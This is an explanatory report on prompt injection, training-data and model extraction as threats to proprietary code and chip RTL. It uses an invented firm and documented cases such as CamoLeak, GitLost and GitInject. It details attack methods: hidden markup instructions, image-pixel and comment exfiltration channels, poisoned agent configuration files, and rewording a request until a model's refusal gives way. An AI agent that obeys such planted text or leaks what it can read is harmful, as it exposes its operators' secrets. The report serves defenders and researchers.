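# Prompt injection and model extraction as threats to proprietary code and chip designs in company AI systems

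## What are the secrets, and where do they sit in a company's AI system?

Prompt injection is an attack that uses text to make a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. Model extraction is an attack that uses a model's answers to queries to recover its parameters or copy its behaviour. Both have become a business problem because companies now let AI systems read their source code and unreleased chip designs, train models on that material, and sell access to models that embody private algorithms. A secret's exposure depends a good deal on where it sits in such a system.

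### Models, windows and agents

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts well across a very large body of text. The weights also come to hold facts that nobody entered one by one. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this knowledge parametric memory, as opposed to context, the text that the model receives along with a question.

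The context window is all the text a model can refer to when it produces its next output. It holds the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the user's questions, earlier answers, and any files or search results the surrounding software has added. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of a million tokens for the company's current Claude models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a limit of 1,050,000.

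Nothing in the context window reliably separates instructions from the material the model is meant to work on. The model receives a sentence from a stranger's bug report as tokens, just as it does a sentence from its owner. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this shared channel for data and instructions in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

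An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to read files, run commands or post comments. The software around the model runs in a loop. It sends the model a prompt, the model outputs a request to open a file, the software adds the file's text to the context window, and the model continues from there. A coding agent does this inside a repository, which holds a project's files and their history. Many coding agents also load a configuration file from the repository and treat it as standing instructions from the project's owner, so some of their instructions come from the same place as the files they work on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files named CLAUDE.md in this way.

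A company that wants a model to know about its own products has two main options. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document store and puts the passages it finds into the model's context window, leaving the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, which changes the weights. This difference matters greatly for secrecy, because an administrator can delete a document from a search index in a minute, but a document used in fine-tuning has no single location in the weights that could be deleted. Models can also sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, which researchers call memorisation. According to Vassilev and colleagues, removing a document's influence exactly means retraining the model, either from scratch or from a version saved earlier. Methods that need less computation only approximate this.

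### Code, and chips that begin as code

Proprietary code is code that a company keeps to itself, including its products' source code, build scripts, tests, internal tools and the comments in which engineers explain why something works. The secret can be an algorithm, even if the program that runs it is unremarkable. Carefully written system prompts may count too; Vassilev and colleagues treat them as possible commercial secrets. Much of this can legally qualify as a trade secret, which is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Repositories also tend to collect passwords and access keys, which are valuable because they open other systems.

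Chip designs belong on this list because they are text for much of a chip's development. Engineers start from a specification, a document that sets out the chip's functions and limits. From it they produce a register-transfer level (RTL) description of the chip's logic, which is often written in Verilog. RTL states which values move between registers, which are small stores of bits, and through what arithmetic, at each tick of the chip's clock. Software then generates the chip's circuits from the RTL.

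After that, electronic design automation (EDA) software, which is used to design and check chips, does most of the translation. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (Wang, Alrahis and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence. A logic-synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. The tool picks gates that a particular manufacturing process offers, so the design is no longer generic. Another tool then turns the netlist into a layout, the exact geometry of the shapes on the silicon. The layout file, commonly in GDSII format, goes to the factory.

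How well a language model can read a chip design depends on the design's format. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) classes hardware code as text, netlists as graphs and layouts as geometry. Language models are therefore well suited to reading specifications and RTL. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) cites tests in which models' Verilog passed simulation 83 to 88 per cent of the time, against 3 to 10 per cent for a hardware dialect of C, and attributes the gap partly to the larger stock of Verilog in training data. Netlists can be written out as text, and researchers have built systems that feed them to language models as lists of neighbouring gates, but they lack most of the names and structure that make RTL intelligible. Layouts are a poor fit for text models, so agents work on them indirectly, by writing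 scripts that drive the EDA tools. Those scripts, along with error logs, test programs and bug reports, are also text that can reveal a design.

Most chip design companies own no factory, and Wang and colleagues report that these companies already fear that the outside firms making their chips will pirate the design or secretly produce extra chips. One older precaution is logic locking, which alters a circuit description so that it works correctly only with a secret key. A leak through an AI system would give the design to someone outside the supply chain, probably as RTL. That may be worse than losing the layout, because a layout fits one manufacturing process, while a thief with RTL can run synthesis again for another. The thief also benefits from the verification already done, which Zang and colleagues put at over 60 per cent of the design cycle. If the stolen RTL lets an attacker find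 a weakness in a chip already on sale, the maker usually cannot repair it, because hardware can't be patched the way software can.

The value of these secrets is harder to estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* gives one example of the labour involved. NVIDIA used to need eight engineers and about ten months to adapt a library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells (the small reusable layouts from which larger circuits are built) to a new manufacturing process. The same job now runs overnight on a single graphics processor. AI is making some parts of a design less work to redo, which should lower the value of stealing those parts. The effect is much smaller for architectural choices and for knowledge of what failed last time.

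### What software and chip firms do with AI

Software companies typically attach a coding agent to a repository. *GitInject* (2026) covers agents that run automatically when an outsider proposes a change or reports a problem. These agents read descriptions and comments written by strangers, and sometimes web pages. They also hold a token that gives them access to the repository, and they can post comments that every contributor sees and run commands on the machine that hosts the job. An agent that only summarised bug reports would need much less access.

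NVIDIA is the best-documented case among chip firms. In *ChipNeMo* (2023), Liu, Ene and colleagues took Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, and trained it further on NVIDIA's internal RTL, test programs, specifications and documentation. *ChipAlign* (2024) puts the size of that material at 24 billion tokens. For the largest version, this extra training took 20,500 hours of processor time, compared with 1.7 million for the original model, so firms that could never build a model from scratch can use the method. The resulting model answers engineers' questions, writes scripts for EDA tools and summarises bug reports. William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in a talk that the training data included "all of the RTL for every GPU ever designed at Nvidia". *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* places the talk at the company's conference in mid-March.

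ChipNeMo also uses RAG. To test the chatbot, Liu and colleagues gave it a store of about 1,800 design documents, split into 67,000 passages of about 512 characters each. At roughly four characters per token, that is eight or nine times what a million-token window holds, so even today the system would need a search step to select passages. NVIDIA thus has secrets in both a model's weights and a search index. It trained its own model partly for security, to avoid sending designs to an outside AI provider. That is sensible, but a risk remains, because access to the model now matters as much as access to the files. Wang and colleagues list a similar case, a debugging model trained on 92,143 pieces of Huawei's hardware code.

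Companies that sell EDA software are adding their own agents. Cadence (2026) announced its ChipStack AI Super Agent on 10 February and said that it "autonomously creates and verifies designs". Bloomberg's *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch* (2026) describes it more modestly, as an assistant that helps engineers design, debug and verify. On 1 June NVIDIA (2026) named Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys among the firms using its software to build "autonomous AI engineers" for simulation and verification. NVIDIA also offers an open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, that customers can train on their own data and run on their own premises, and it suggests they start with Synopsys's long-running verification agents and Siemens's Questa One toolkit. Although vendors' announcements are a poor guide to how well these products work, they are good evidence of what the products need to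 read, which includes the RTL in the case of verification agents.

### One invented firm and four hiding places

Take an invented company, Pellworth Semiconductor, which designs video chips and licenses parts of its designs to other manufacturers. It runs three AI systems.

Pellworth's coding agent works across the company's repositories. Most are private and hold RTL and the software that runs on the chips. One is public, so that customers can download drivers and report bugs, and the agent answers those reports. The company's Verilog assistant helps licensees connect Pellworth's circuits to their own. Pellworth fine-tuned it on fifteen years of designs and linked it to an index of manuals and specifications, some of which only staff should see. The third system is a paid online service. Customers submit a description of a circuit, and the service estimates how much power the circuit will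 draw. Its estimates are better than rivals', and Pellworth has never let the algorithm leave its own servers.

A secret can sit in four places here. The private RTL is in files the agent can open, whether or not it needs them. The staff-only specifications are in the search index. The assistant's weights contain traces of fifteen years of designs. The Service's behaviour reveals the power-estimation algorithm a little at a time.

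| Where the secret sits | Attack that threatens it | Who can attempt it | What the attacker would obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an agent's reach | Indirect prompt injection | Anyone who can place text where the agent will read it | Files and access keys, word for word, if there is a way to send them out |
| In a search index | Prompts that make the assistant repeat retrieved passages | Anyone who can question the assistant | Parts of confidential documents, often word for word |
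| In model weights | Training-data extraction | Anyone who can question the model | Whatever code or RTL the model has memorised |
| In the behaviour of a service | Model extraction | Any customer with enough queries | A working imitation, or some of the model's parameters |

The column on who can attempt each attack uses Vassilev and colleagues' distinction between query access, which lets an attacker put questions to the model, and resource control, which lets an attacker alter something the model will read. Pellworth can hinder attackers who depend on query access by closing customer accounts and capping the number of queries. Neither step affects a stranger who attacks through a bug report without querying the agent.

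### Three attacks that people confuse

Indirect prompt injection places an attacker's instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a file, an email or an issue (a bug report or request on a project's page). It exploits the agent's tendency to follow instructions. At Pellworth, a hostile bug report might get the agent to open a private file and quote it in a public reply, even if the model had never trained on that file. The reply would be an exfiltration channel, which is any route by which data an agent has read can reach an attacker. In GitLost, a flaw in GitHub's agent workflows, a single public issue could extract data from private repositories, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

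A user can also inject instructions by typing them directly, which is one way to get at Pellworth's search index. Injection may not be necessary, though. Vassilev and colleagues note that people can sometimes obtain the text of documents in a model's context just by asking for it.

Training-data extraction is prompting a model so that it outputs memorised training data. The text comes from the model's weights, so the assistant doesn't need to open a file or run a search. A licensee of Pellworth might type the opening lines of a circuit it knows about and let the assistant complete it. Extraction generally works better from a longer or more specific opening, so the attacker's prior knowledge matters a lot. The danger to chip designs is more than theoretical. Knechtel and colleagues report that VeriLeaky, a study of models fine-tuned on hardware code, recovered industrial-grade cryptographic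 circuits from those models.

Model extraction gives the attacker a model that imitates the original, but no documents. Someone who sends Pellworth's power estimator a hundred thousand circuits and trains a model on the answers ends up with a second estimator, and may never see a line of the original's code. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It is an ordinary and legitimate practice if the original model's owner permits it; otherwise it is a form of model extraction. Researchers often judge the copy by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the original, whether or not that output is correct.

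Part of the confusion arises because the literature defines model extraction inconsistently. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) include training-data extraction and prompt theft, because both take something out of a model. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues limits the term to details of a model's architecture and parameters. Read strictly, that definition would exclude the rival with a second estimator, who has learned neither. For an owner of secrets, it is more useful to ask what the attacker obtains, because the defences depend on it. Differential privacy, for example, is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single record in its training data. It could make Pellworth's assistant less likely to reproduce an old design. It gives no guarantee against model extraction,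 as Vassilev and colleagues point out, because it protects the data but does not prevent copying of the model's behaviour. It also would not protect the original files that the coding agent can open.

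## How does a planted instruction make a coding agent give away private code?

A coding agent can give away private code when it follows instructions in a stranger's text as if they were part of its task. This is possible because the agent receives instructions and data through the same channel. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) doubts that a warning in the operator's prompt can prevent this every time.

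### Instructions and data in one stream

Willison coined the term prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Programs use SQL to query databases. Carelessly written websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a query, so a visitor who typed SQL could change the query and read other people's records. Programmers fixed this by sending the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for text it should only read. Developers can label the untrusted text and train the model to give it less authority. This helps, but the labels are also tokens, and the model's response to them is only a learned tendency that varies with the wording, and even between runs on the same wording.

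Better labels would not fully solve the problem. A Hacker News commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) argued that prompt injection is unavoidable "because the user input is intended as instruction." This argument fits an agent that answers bug reports, though it is too strong for one that only sorts them into categories. If a customer asks on Pellworth's public page which driver supports a certain board, the agent should look it up and reply. If the next person asks what a file in a private repository contains, the request has the same grammar. It is improper because of who is asking and who will see the reply, and neither fact appears in the sentence. Sasi Levi of Noma Security similarly says in SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* that natural language,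 unlike SQL, has no clean syntactic boundary between data and instruction.

Attackers can also hide the planted text from people. Descriptions on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, are written in a markup language that allows comments. Browsers don't display these comments, but a model that receives the raw text gets them too. A developer who reads the page carefully before handing it to an assistant would therefore see nothing wrong. Microsoft (2026) found instructions hidden this way in public repositories whose owners used AI workflows.

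Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its maker's rules. He worries that developers who confuse the two will dismiss prompt injection as merely embarrassing for the vendor. A jailbreak at Pellworth might harm the company that made the model, but an injection would harm Pellworth itself.

### Three conditions for a theft

Willison argues that theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to content an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate outward. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Following a planted instruction is not enough by itself to give anything away. *GitInject* finds the trifecta in agents that automatically review changes from outsiders.

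The theft requires that the attacker's words reach the model, that the agent can read the secret, and that the secret can travel back to the attacker. Removing any one of these conditions stops it. Pellworth's agent meets all three whenever it answers a bug report. If the company gave the agent a key that opens only the public driver repository, a hostile report could still take control of it, but the agent could reveal only what anyone can already download. If the agent kept its access to the RTL but read only text written by the company's own engineers, no outsider would be giving it orders. If it read both hostile reports and private RTL but could write only to a page inside the company, an attacker might hijack it completely and still learn nothing.

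A hijacked agent that cannot send data out might still delete files or insert a bad line of code into a driver, so the three conditions are a test for theft, not for general safety.

Each condition is also harder to remove than it looks. *GitInject* points out that untrusted content can also arrive in the comments of third-party libraries, so closing the bug tracker to strangers would not be enough. The private data an agent can reach depends on its keys, which often give access to more than anyone remembers. Outward routes are the hardest to remove. Willison calls them almost limitless, since a tool that can load an image or offer the user a link can pass information to an attacker. Microsoft advises a stricter rule than his, which is to treat a workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has even one of secrets, tools for reading files, or a way to communicate externally.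 The rule will flag some harmless setups, but that seems acceptable given how easily even a careful company can overlook an outward route, as GitHub did in its own chat assistant.

### CamoLeak: text leaves through pictures

GitHub Copilot Chat is an assistant built into GitHub's website that answers developers' questions about code. In June 2025 a researcher at the security firm Legit Security found a way to make it send private text to an outsider. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes the method and rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on a common severity scale. VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* identifies the researcher as Omer Mayraz and dates the public disclosure to 8 October 2025.

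The attack began with a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Mayraz put instructions for Copilot in a hidden comment in the description. The project's owner received the usual notification, without the hidden text. When another user opened the page and asked Copilot to explain the change, the whole description, including the hidden comment, entered the context window.

Copilot works with the permissions of whoever is asking, which it needs because developers often ask about private code. Mayraz therefore only had to place text on a page that the victim would ask Copilot about, and Copilot could then open the victim's private files for him. He did not need a stolen password or his own access to the private repositories.

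Getting the text out was harder. In Mayraz's first version, Copilot encoded the private text in a web address and displayed it as a link, which sent him the text if the victim clicked it. An image would not have needed a click, because browsers load images automatically, but GitHub blocks browsers from loading images directly from other sites. It shows outside images only through Camo, a relay that fetches them, and every Camo address carries a cryptographic signature that only GitHub can produce. Copilot could not write a new Camo address containing the stolen text, because Camo would reject it without a signature.

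Mayraz had GitHub sign an address for each letter and symbol in advance, each leading to a picture on his own server, and put the full set in the hidden comment. The instructions then had Copilot write out the private text as a row of these pictures. Each picture was a single transparent pixel, so the victim saw nothing. The victim's browser requested the pictures in order, and Mayraz's server received the text one character at a time. The signatures worked as GitHub had designed them, guaranteeing that it had approved each address, but they did not cover the order of the addresses, which carried the message.

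In the demonstrations, Mayraz extracted the description of an undisclosed software vulnerability from an issue in a private project. He also had Copilot search the victim's entire codebase for the name of an Amazon cloud key and send out the result. The second attack is more worrying for a company because the attacker didn't need to know which file held the key. Legit Security describes a researcher's test, and a private repository shown in its account is its own, but Dataconomy (2025) ran a headline saying attackers had done this to GitHub repositories.

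On 14 August 2025, GitHub reported that it had fixed the problem by turning off all image display in Copilot Chat. Willison had observed two months earlier that vendors almost always respond to such attacks by closing the route by which data leaves. This fix reliably stops the theft by removing the third condition, because a browser that never requests an image cannot leak anything through one. It does not prevent the first half of the attack. Mayraz had also used a hidden comment to make Copilot recommend a malicious software package to another user, which requires no images.

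VPNCentral lists CamoLeak as CVE-2025-59145, a number from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but other reporting ties that number to an unrelated software package. Legit Security's disclosure gives no number, so it is safer to look up CamoLeak by name.

### GitLost: an agent answers in public

CamoLeak required a person to open a page and ask a question. GitHub Agentic Workflows, available as a preview since February 2026, can run unattended. A team describes a task in ordinary language, and GitHub's software turns the description into a job that starts when a chosen event occurs in the repository. An AI agent then reads the relevant material and responds.

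Levi's *GitLost* (6 July 2026) describes a test of one such workflow, which started whenever an issue was assigned to someone. The agent read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and could read other public and private repositories in the same organisation.

Levi's team wrote an issue in a public repository that looked like a sales executive's note after a customer meeting. It listed a few follow-up items. One was a question about the public repository's README (the introductory file that most projects have), which made the list look routine. Another was a request for a private repository's README. Once the issue was assigned, the agent fetched both files and posted their contents in a comment that anyone could read.

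The agent leaked very little. Its reply, reproduced in mcp.directory's *GitLost*, shows a private README containing only the repository's name and a description of a few words. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that the repositories were Noma's own. The demonstration is still serious because the agent would have needed no further permission to open a source file in the same repository. However, it does not show that the agent would have copied out a long and obviously sensitive file without refusing.

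As Levi says, an attacker only has to open an issue and wait, but someone or something at the target must then trigger the workflow. In Levi's account, a GitHub automation assigned the issue, while mcp.directory says the researchers assigned it themselves. If a company assigns issues by hand, a person could notice an odd request when assigning them, though the request in this case hardly looked odd. Levi also reports that the attack worked with other triggers.

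According to mcp.directory, GitHub's safeguards kept the real access keys from the agent, made its connection to GitHub read-only, and let it only propose comments, which a separate job then published. These safeguards did not stop the attack, which required only reading a file and posting one comment. Read-only access prevents an attacker from altering code, but still exposes any secrets the agent can read.

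The model's refusals were another obstacle. Levi's team tried variations of the request until one beginning with the word "Additionally" got an answer. According to Expert Insights, the word made the request look like the continuation of an existing task. That is plausible, but a single success found by trial and error is weak evidence for it, because a model's output varies so much between runs. Reports also differ on which model was involved. Expert Insights refers to GitHub Copilot, but the workflow file reprinted by mcp.directory, which is better evidence, names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In either case, the test shows that an attacker with time to experiment could get past the refusal, but it gives little indication of how often a first attempt would work.

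### Was GitLost a flaw or a misconfiguration?

Several developers objected that Noma had created the problem, and they had a point. The workflow file requested read access only to its own repository. As mcp.directory explains, the agent reached the private repository through a separate access token, which the researchers had created with a wider scope. One commenter quoted GitHub's documentation, which already advised teams to limit access to as few repositories as possible. Another, on Hacker News, compared the setup to giving an ordinary build job access to secrets and then running it on code changes proposed by strangers, a mistake developers have known about for years.

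mcp.directory replies that any proof of concept has to create the conditions it is meant to demonstrate. What matters, on this view, is how many real companies have connected a broad token to an agent that also reads public issues. It suspects that many have, since one token for the whole organisation is much less trouble than a separate token for each repository. That is a reasonable guess, but it is a guess, and a proper count would do more to settle the importance of GitLost than further argument about the label.

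The objectors are right about the token, but a better-designed product would have limited the harm. In Noma's test, one guard could restrict which repositories the agent read. Another limited the agent to posting a single comment but accepted any text in it. Nothing checked whether the comment contained material from a private repository. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a stricter scheme that attaches secrecy labels to data. An agent may write to a place only if that place's label covers everything in the agent's own label. An agent carrying a private repository's label could not then comment on a public issue, whatever the request said.

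GitLost is best described as a dangerous configuration that the product permitted, made worse by a safeguard that failed. Expert Insights takes much the same view. Companies therefore can't wait for a patch and have to check their own tokens. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, says firms that give an agent access to private repositories should treat everything in them "as one well-crafted issue away from public." That is about right for Pellworth's agent, which answers the public and can open the RTL, but it goes too far for an agent that never reads outsiders' text.

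Noma informed GitHub before publishing and proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. When The Next Web published *'GitLost'*, GitHub had not added the note or replied to questions from The Register, a technology news site. In a later account, *GitLost*, Callahan (2026) reports that GitHub issued no advisory or public statement but did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. Kiteworks also mentions an update in its later account, *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*. These are secondary accounts, one of them a vendor's newsletter, but the simplest explanation is that GitHub added the warning after the first news stories appeared. None of the coverage reports a change to the product's code.

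### The same pattern in other tools

Like GitLost, an earlier attack began with a public issue, but it leaked private data through a pull request instead. GitHub provides an official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. With it, a developer's agent can read issues, open the developer's private repositories and submit pull requests. Willison notes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one tool met all three conditions on its own. In 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security firm Invariant Labs filed a public issue disguised as a friendly suggestion for giving a project's author more recognition. It directed the agent to gather information from all the author's repositories. The agent included private details in a pull request on the public repository. BeyondMachines gives Claude Desktop as an example of a program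 that developers connect to the server, and advises particular caution when asking an agent to review public issues.

Legit Security also found a vulnerability in GitLab Duo, the assistant of a rival code-hosting service, before it disclosed CamoLeak. In June 2025, Willison listed that case with the GitHub MCP attack and one on Microsoft 365 Copilot, all reported within a few weeks. Three different companies made these products, so one team's carelessness is unlikely to explain all three cases.

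This kind of attack was still possible a year later. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reported on 22 July that hidden text in a pull request could manipulate agents using the official MCP server for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. The agent would access sensitive information with the developer's permissions, without the reviewer knowing. This closely resembles the first half of CamoLeak, except that the agent reaches the code through an MCP server instead of a chat window on the website.

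These cases differ in whose access the attacker uses. In CamoLeak, the GitHub MCP case and the Azure DevOps case, the attacker uses the access of a developer who happens to ask for help with a page containing the planted instruction. A senior engineer at Pellworth may be able to open nearly every design the company owns, so the attacker could steal a lot, but has to wait for the right person. In GitLost, the attacker uses the access an administrator granted to an unattended job. That access may be much narrower, and a company can reduce it without inconveniencing any engineer, but the job responds at any hour, with nobody there to notice an odd reply.

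### How much can leave, and by what route?

The exfiltration channel determines whether the theft works and how much the attacker can take. The main kinds differ greatly in how much data they can carry and how likely anyone is to notice them.

| Channel | What it requires | Who might notice | Rough capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | The user's program loads images automatically | Almost nobody, if the image is a transparent pixel | One character per request in CamoLeak |
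| Link | The user clicks | The user, who sees an unexpected link | Up to a few thousand characters per click |
| Public comment or pull request | The agent has permission to post | Anyone who reads the page | Tens of thousands of characters per comment |
| Network command or browser visit | The agent can run commands or open web pages, and no firewall stops it | Someone who monitors network traffic | Whole files, or an entire repository |

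Suppose an attacker wants a 40-character access key and a 12,000-character RTL file (300 lines of 40 characters) from Pellworth. With CamoLeak's method, the key takes 40 image requests. If each signed address is 200 characters long (a round figure for illustration), the assistant has to write 8,000 characters of addresses, or about 2,000 tokens at four characters per token. That is an ordinary length for a chat answer.

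The RTL file takes 12,000 requests, so the assistant would have to write 2.4 million characters of addresses, or some 600,000 tokens, in the correct order. No chat answer is that long. The attacker could divide the file among many answers, but each would need another visit from the victim. If each address stood for two characters, the file would take half as many requests, but the planted text would need about 9,000 addresses instead of about 95. Those addresses would fill around 1.8 million characters, far too many for a pull request's description. This kind of channel suits passwords, keys and short passages, such as the vulnerability description that Mayraz extracted. It is a poor way to steal a chip design directly, although a stolen key may give the attacker a much better way to get it.

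A link can hold more, but not the whole RTL file. Mayraz's first version encodes each character as two, so the key becomes 80 characters and fits easily, but the RTL file becomes 24,000. Many web servers reject addresses longer than about 8,000 characters, so the attacker would need to split the file across several links and get the victim to click all of them.

A single public comment can easily hold the whole RTL file. GitLost's workflow allowed one comment per run, so a larger theft would require more issues and more runs, each leaving a visible trace. An alert employee could delete the comment, but others might already have copied it. A company also can't count on employees noticing a leak. Glow's *PixelLeak* found more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub with no attacker involved, many through coding agents that added screenshots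 to their work.

Network access removes most of these limits. An agent that can run commands may be able to send a file of any size to an outside server in one step. A browser can serve a similar purpose. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a test by the security firm PromptArmor against Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with built-in agents. PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that posed as a technical guide. After reading the page, Google's Gemini model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out by directing a browser agent to a malicious site. A developer who had only asked for help with documentation could lose code this way, with no public comment to reveal the theft.

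Attackers also have to find what they want, but not knowing a private repository's name hinders them less than it appears to. Levi's issue named the repository, which the researchers could do because they owned it, and a stranger might have to guess. But the GitHub MCP attack covered all of the author's repositories without naming them, and CamoLeak used Copilot's own search to look for a key. An outsider who had never seen a file list from Pellworth could likewise tell Pellworth's agent to search for the name of a video chip that the company had already announced.

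## How often do injection attacks on coding agents succeed?

Measured success rates for injection attacks on coding agents range from 0 to 100 per cent, mostly because studies differ in where the attacker puts the text, how many tries the attacker gets, and what counts as a success. CamoLeak and GitLost showed that particular thefts were possible, but a company deciding whether to let an agent read strangers' text also needs to know how often such attacks work.

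### GitInject: live attacks on real workflows

*GitInject* covers the setup in Pellworth's public repository, where an agent responds to outsiders without an employee approving each run first. Many projects could be similarly exposed. In September 2026, a GitHub search returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's, though some of these workflows do not respond to outsiders.

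For each run, the researchers created a new GitHub repository, installed a workflow, and submitted a hostile pull request or issue. The agent ran on GitHub's machines with real access keys and restrictions. A program then checked the repository for signs that the attack had succeeded, such as a key in a public comment, and deleted the repository. A simple program can't recognise a misleading code review, so a language model judged the attacks that aimed to produce one, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand.

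Researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times. Not every attack suits every workflow, so this made 23 combinations. Fifteen of them worked against at least one model, and at least one serious attack succeeded against each provider's agent. Four of the fifteen only wasted the owner's money, by submitting an enormous pull request that cost up to $1.11 to process.

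The others mostly aimed to steal an access key or corrupt a review. In one, the pull request added a security module with a flaw that an attacker could exploit by timing its responses, and a configuration file saying that another team would check that kind of code. Claude's review left out the flaw, which Claude had reported in a run without the file.

The results depended heavily on where the researchers put the instructions. The table counts the attacks that worked on each model, leaving out those that only wasted money.

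| Model | Instructions in a pull request or issue | Instructions in a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

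The GPT models faced only two attacks in the middle column because OpenAI's workflow doesn't handle issues. Six of the nine models resisted every attack in pull requests and issues, but four of those six obeyed instructions in a configuration file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of attack. Each was its company's newest model in the test, which is encouraging, but Google's newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, obeyed the configuration file both times. Two configuration-file attacks per model are too few to establish a trend.

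### Why agents trust the file

The model receives the text of a pull request as material from a user, and developers have trained recent models to be wary of instructions there. Instructions in a configuration file carry more authority. The workflow first copies the proposed version of the project onto the machine, including any files the outsider has added. If those files include a configuration file, the agent's software loads it as the owner's instructions before the model reads the pull request. Anthropic's workflow directs the model to "always read and follow" this file, and the model cannot tell by then who wrote it.

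In these tests, an attack's success depended on where the instruction was placed, not how it was worded. One attack tried to recover the key that Google's agent uses to reach its model. On each of three Gemini models, the instruction failed in all five runs when it was in the pull request's description and succeeded in all five when it was in a configuration file. The researchers also reworded two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times each. All 20 versions worked in a configuration file and failed in a pull request.

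The same two attacks also worked through configuration files in every run on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On Hugging Face, though, the key theft also worked through the pull request's text in all five runs, and the corrupted review worked that way in one of five. A model may therefore follow an instruction on one platform but not on another, perhaps because the surrounding software labels the text differently.

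Agent makers can't just give these files less authority, because agents need to learn a project's real conventions, and a file that the agent could ignore would be of little use. Agent makers could instead refuse to load such files from a version of the project that the owner hasn't accepted, which is roughly what *GitInject* recommends. But it is hard to keep a complete list of these files, because the makers keep adding new kinds that their agents treat as instructions.

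### What simulated tests missed

Live tests are slow, taking a minute or two per run, so most researchers use simulations, in which software imitates the agent's tools and returns invented results. *GitInject* compared three such benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live results for the same 69 cases. Fourteen of the attacks had worked on GitHub. AgentDojo classed ten of these as safe, and the other two classed all 14 as safe.

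The misses came from details of GitHub's machines that the simulation lacks. When a workflow copies a project onto a machine, it normally leaves an access key in a settings file, which a hijacked agent can open. In a simulation, the agent makes the same request, but the file doesn't exist, so the imitation tool returns nothing and the benchmark records a failed attack even though the model obeyed. AgentDojo also wrongly predicted success in eight cases where GitHub's real restrictions block the attack.

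InjecAgent and ToolEmu still matched the live results more often than AgentDojo did, in 80 per cent of cases against 74, because they predicted that every attack would fail and most did. However, the miss rates are weak evidence about simulation in general. Six of the ten tasks behind the comparison relied on things that exist only on a live machine, which these benchmarks were not designed to include.

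### What each countermeasure cost

The researchers then tested seven defensive setups against nine attacks delivered through pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much each setup reduced the agents' usefulness.

| Setup | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 | 9 |
| Keep the access key off the disk | 5 | 6 |
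| Restrict the commands the agent can run | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including configuration files, before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| Respond only to trusted contributors | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge changes | 4 | 9 |
| Key, command and Markdown measures together | 4 | 2 |
| Those three plus the trusted-contributor rule | 3 | 0 |

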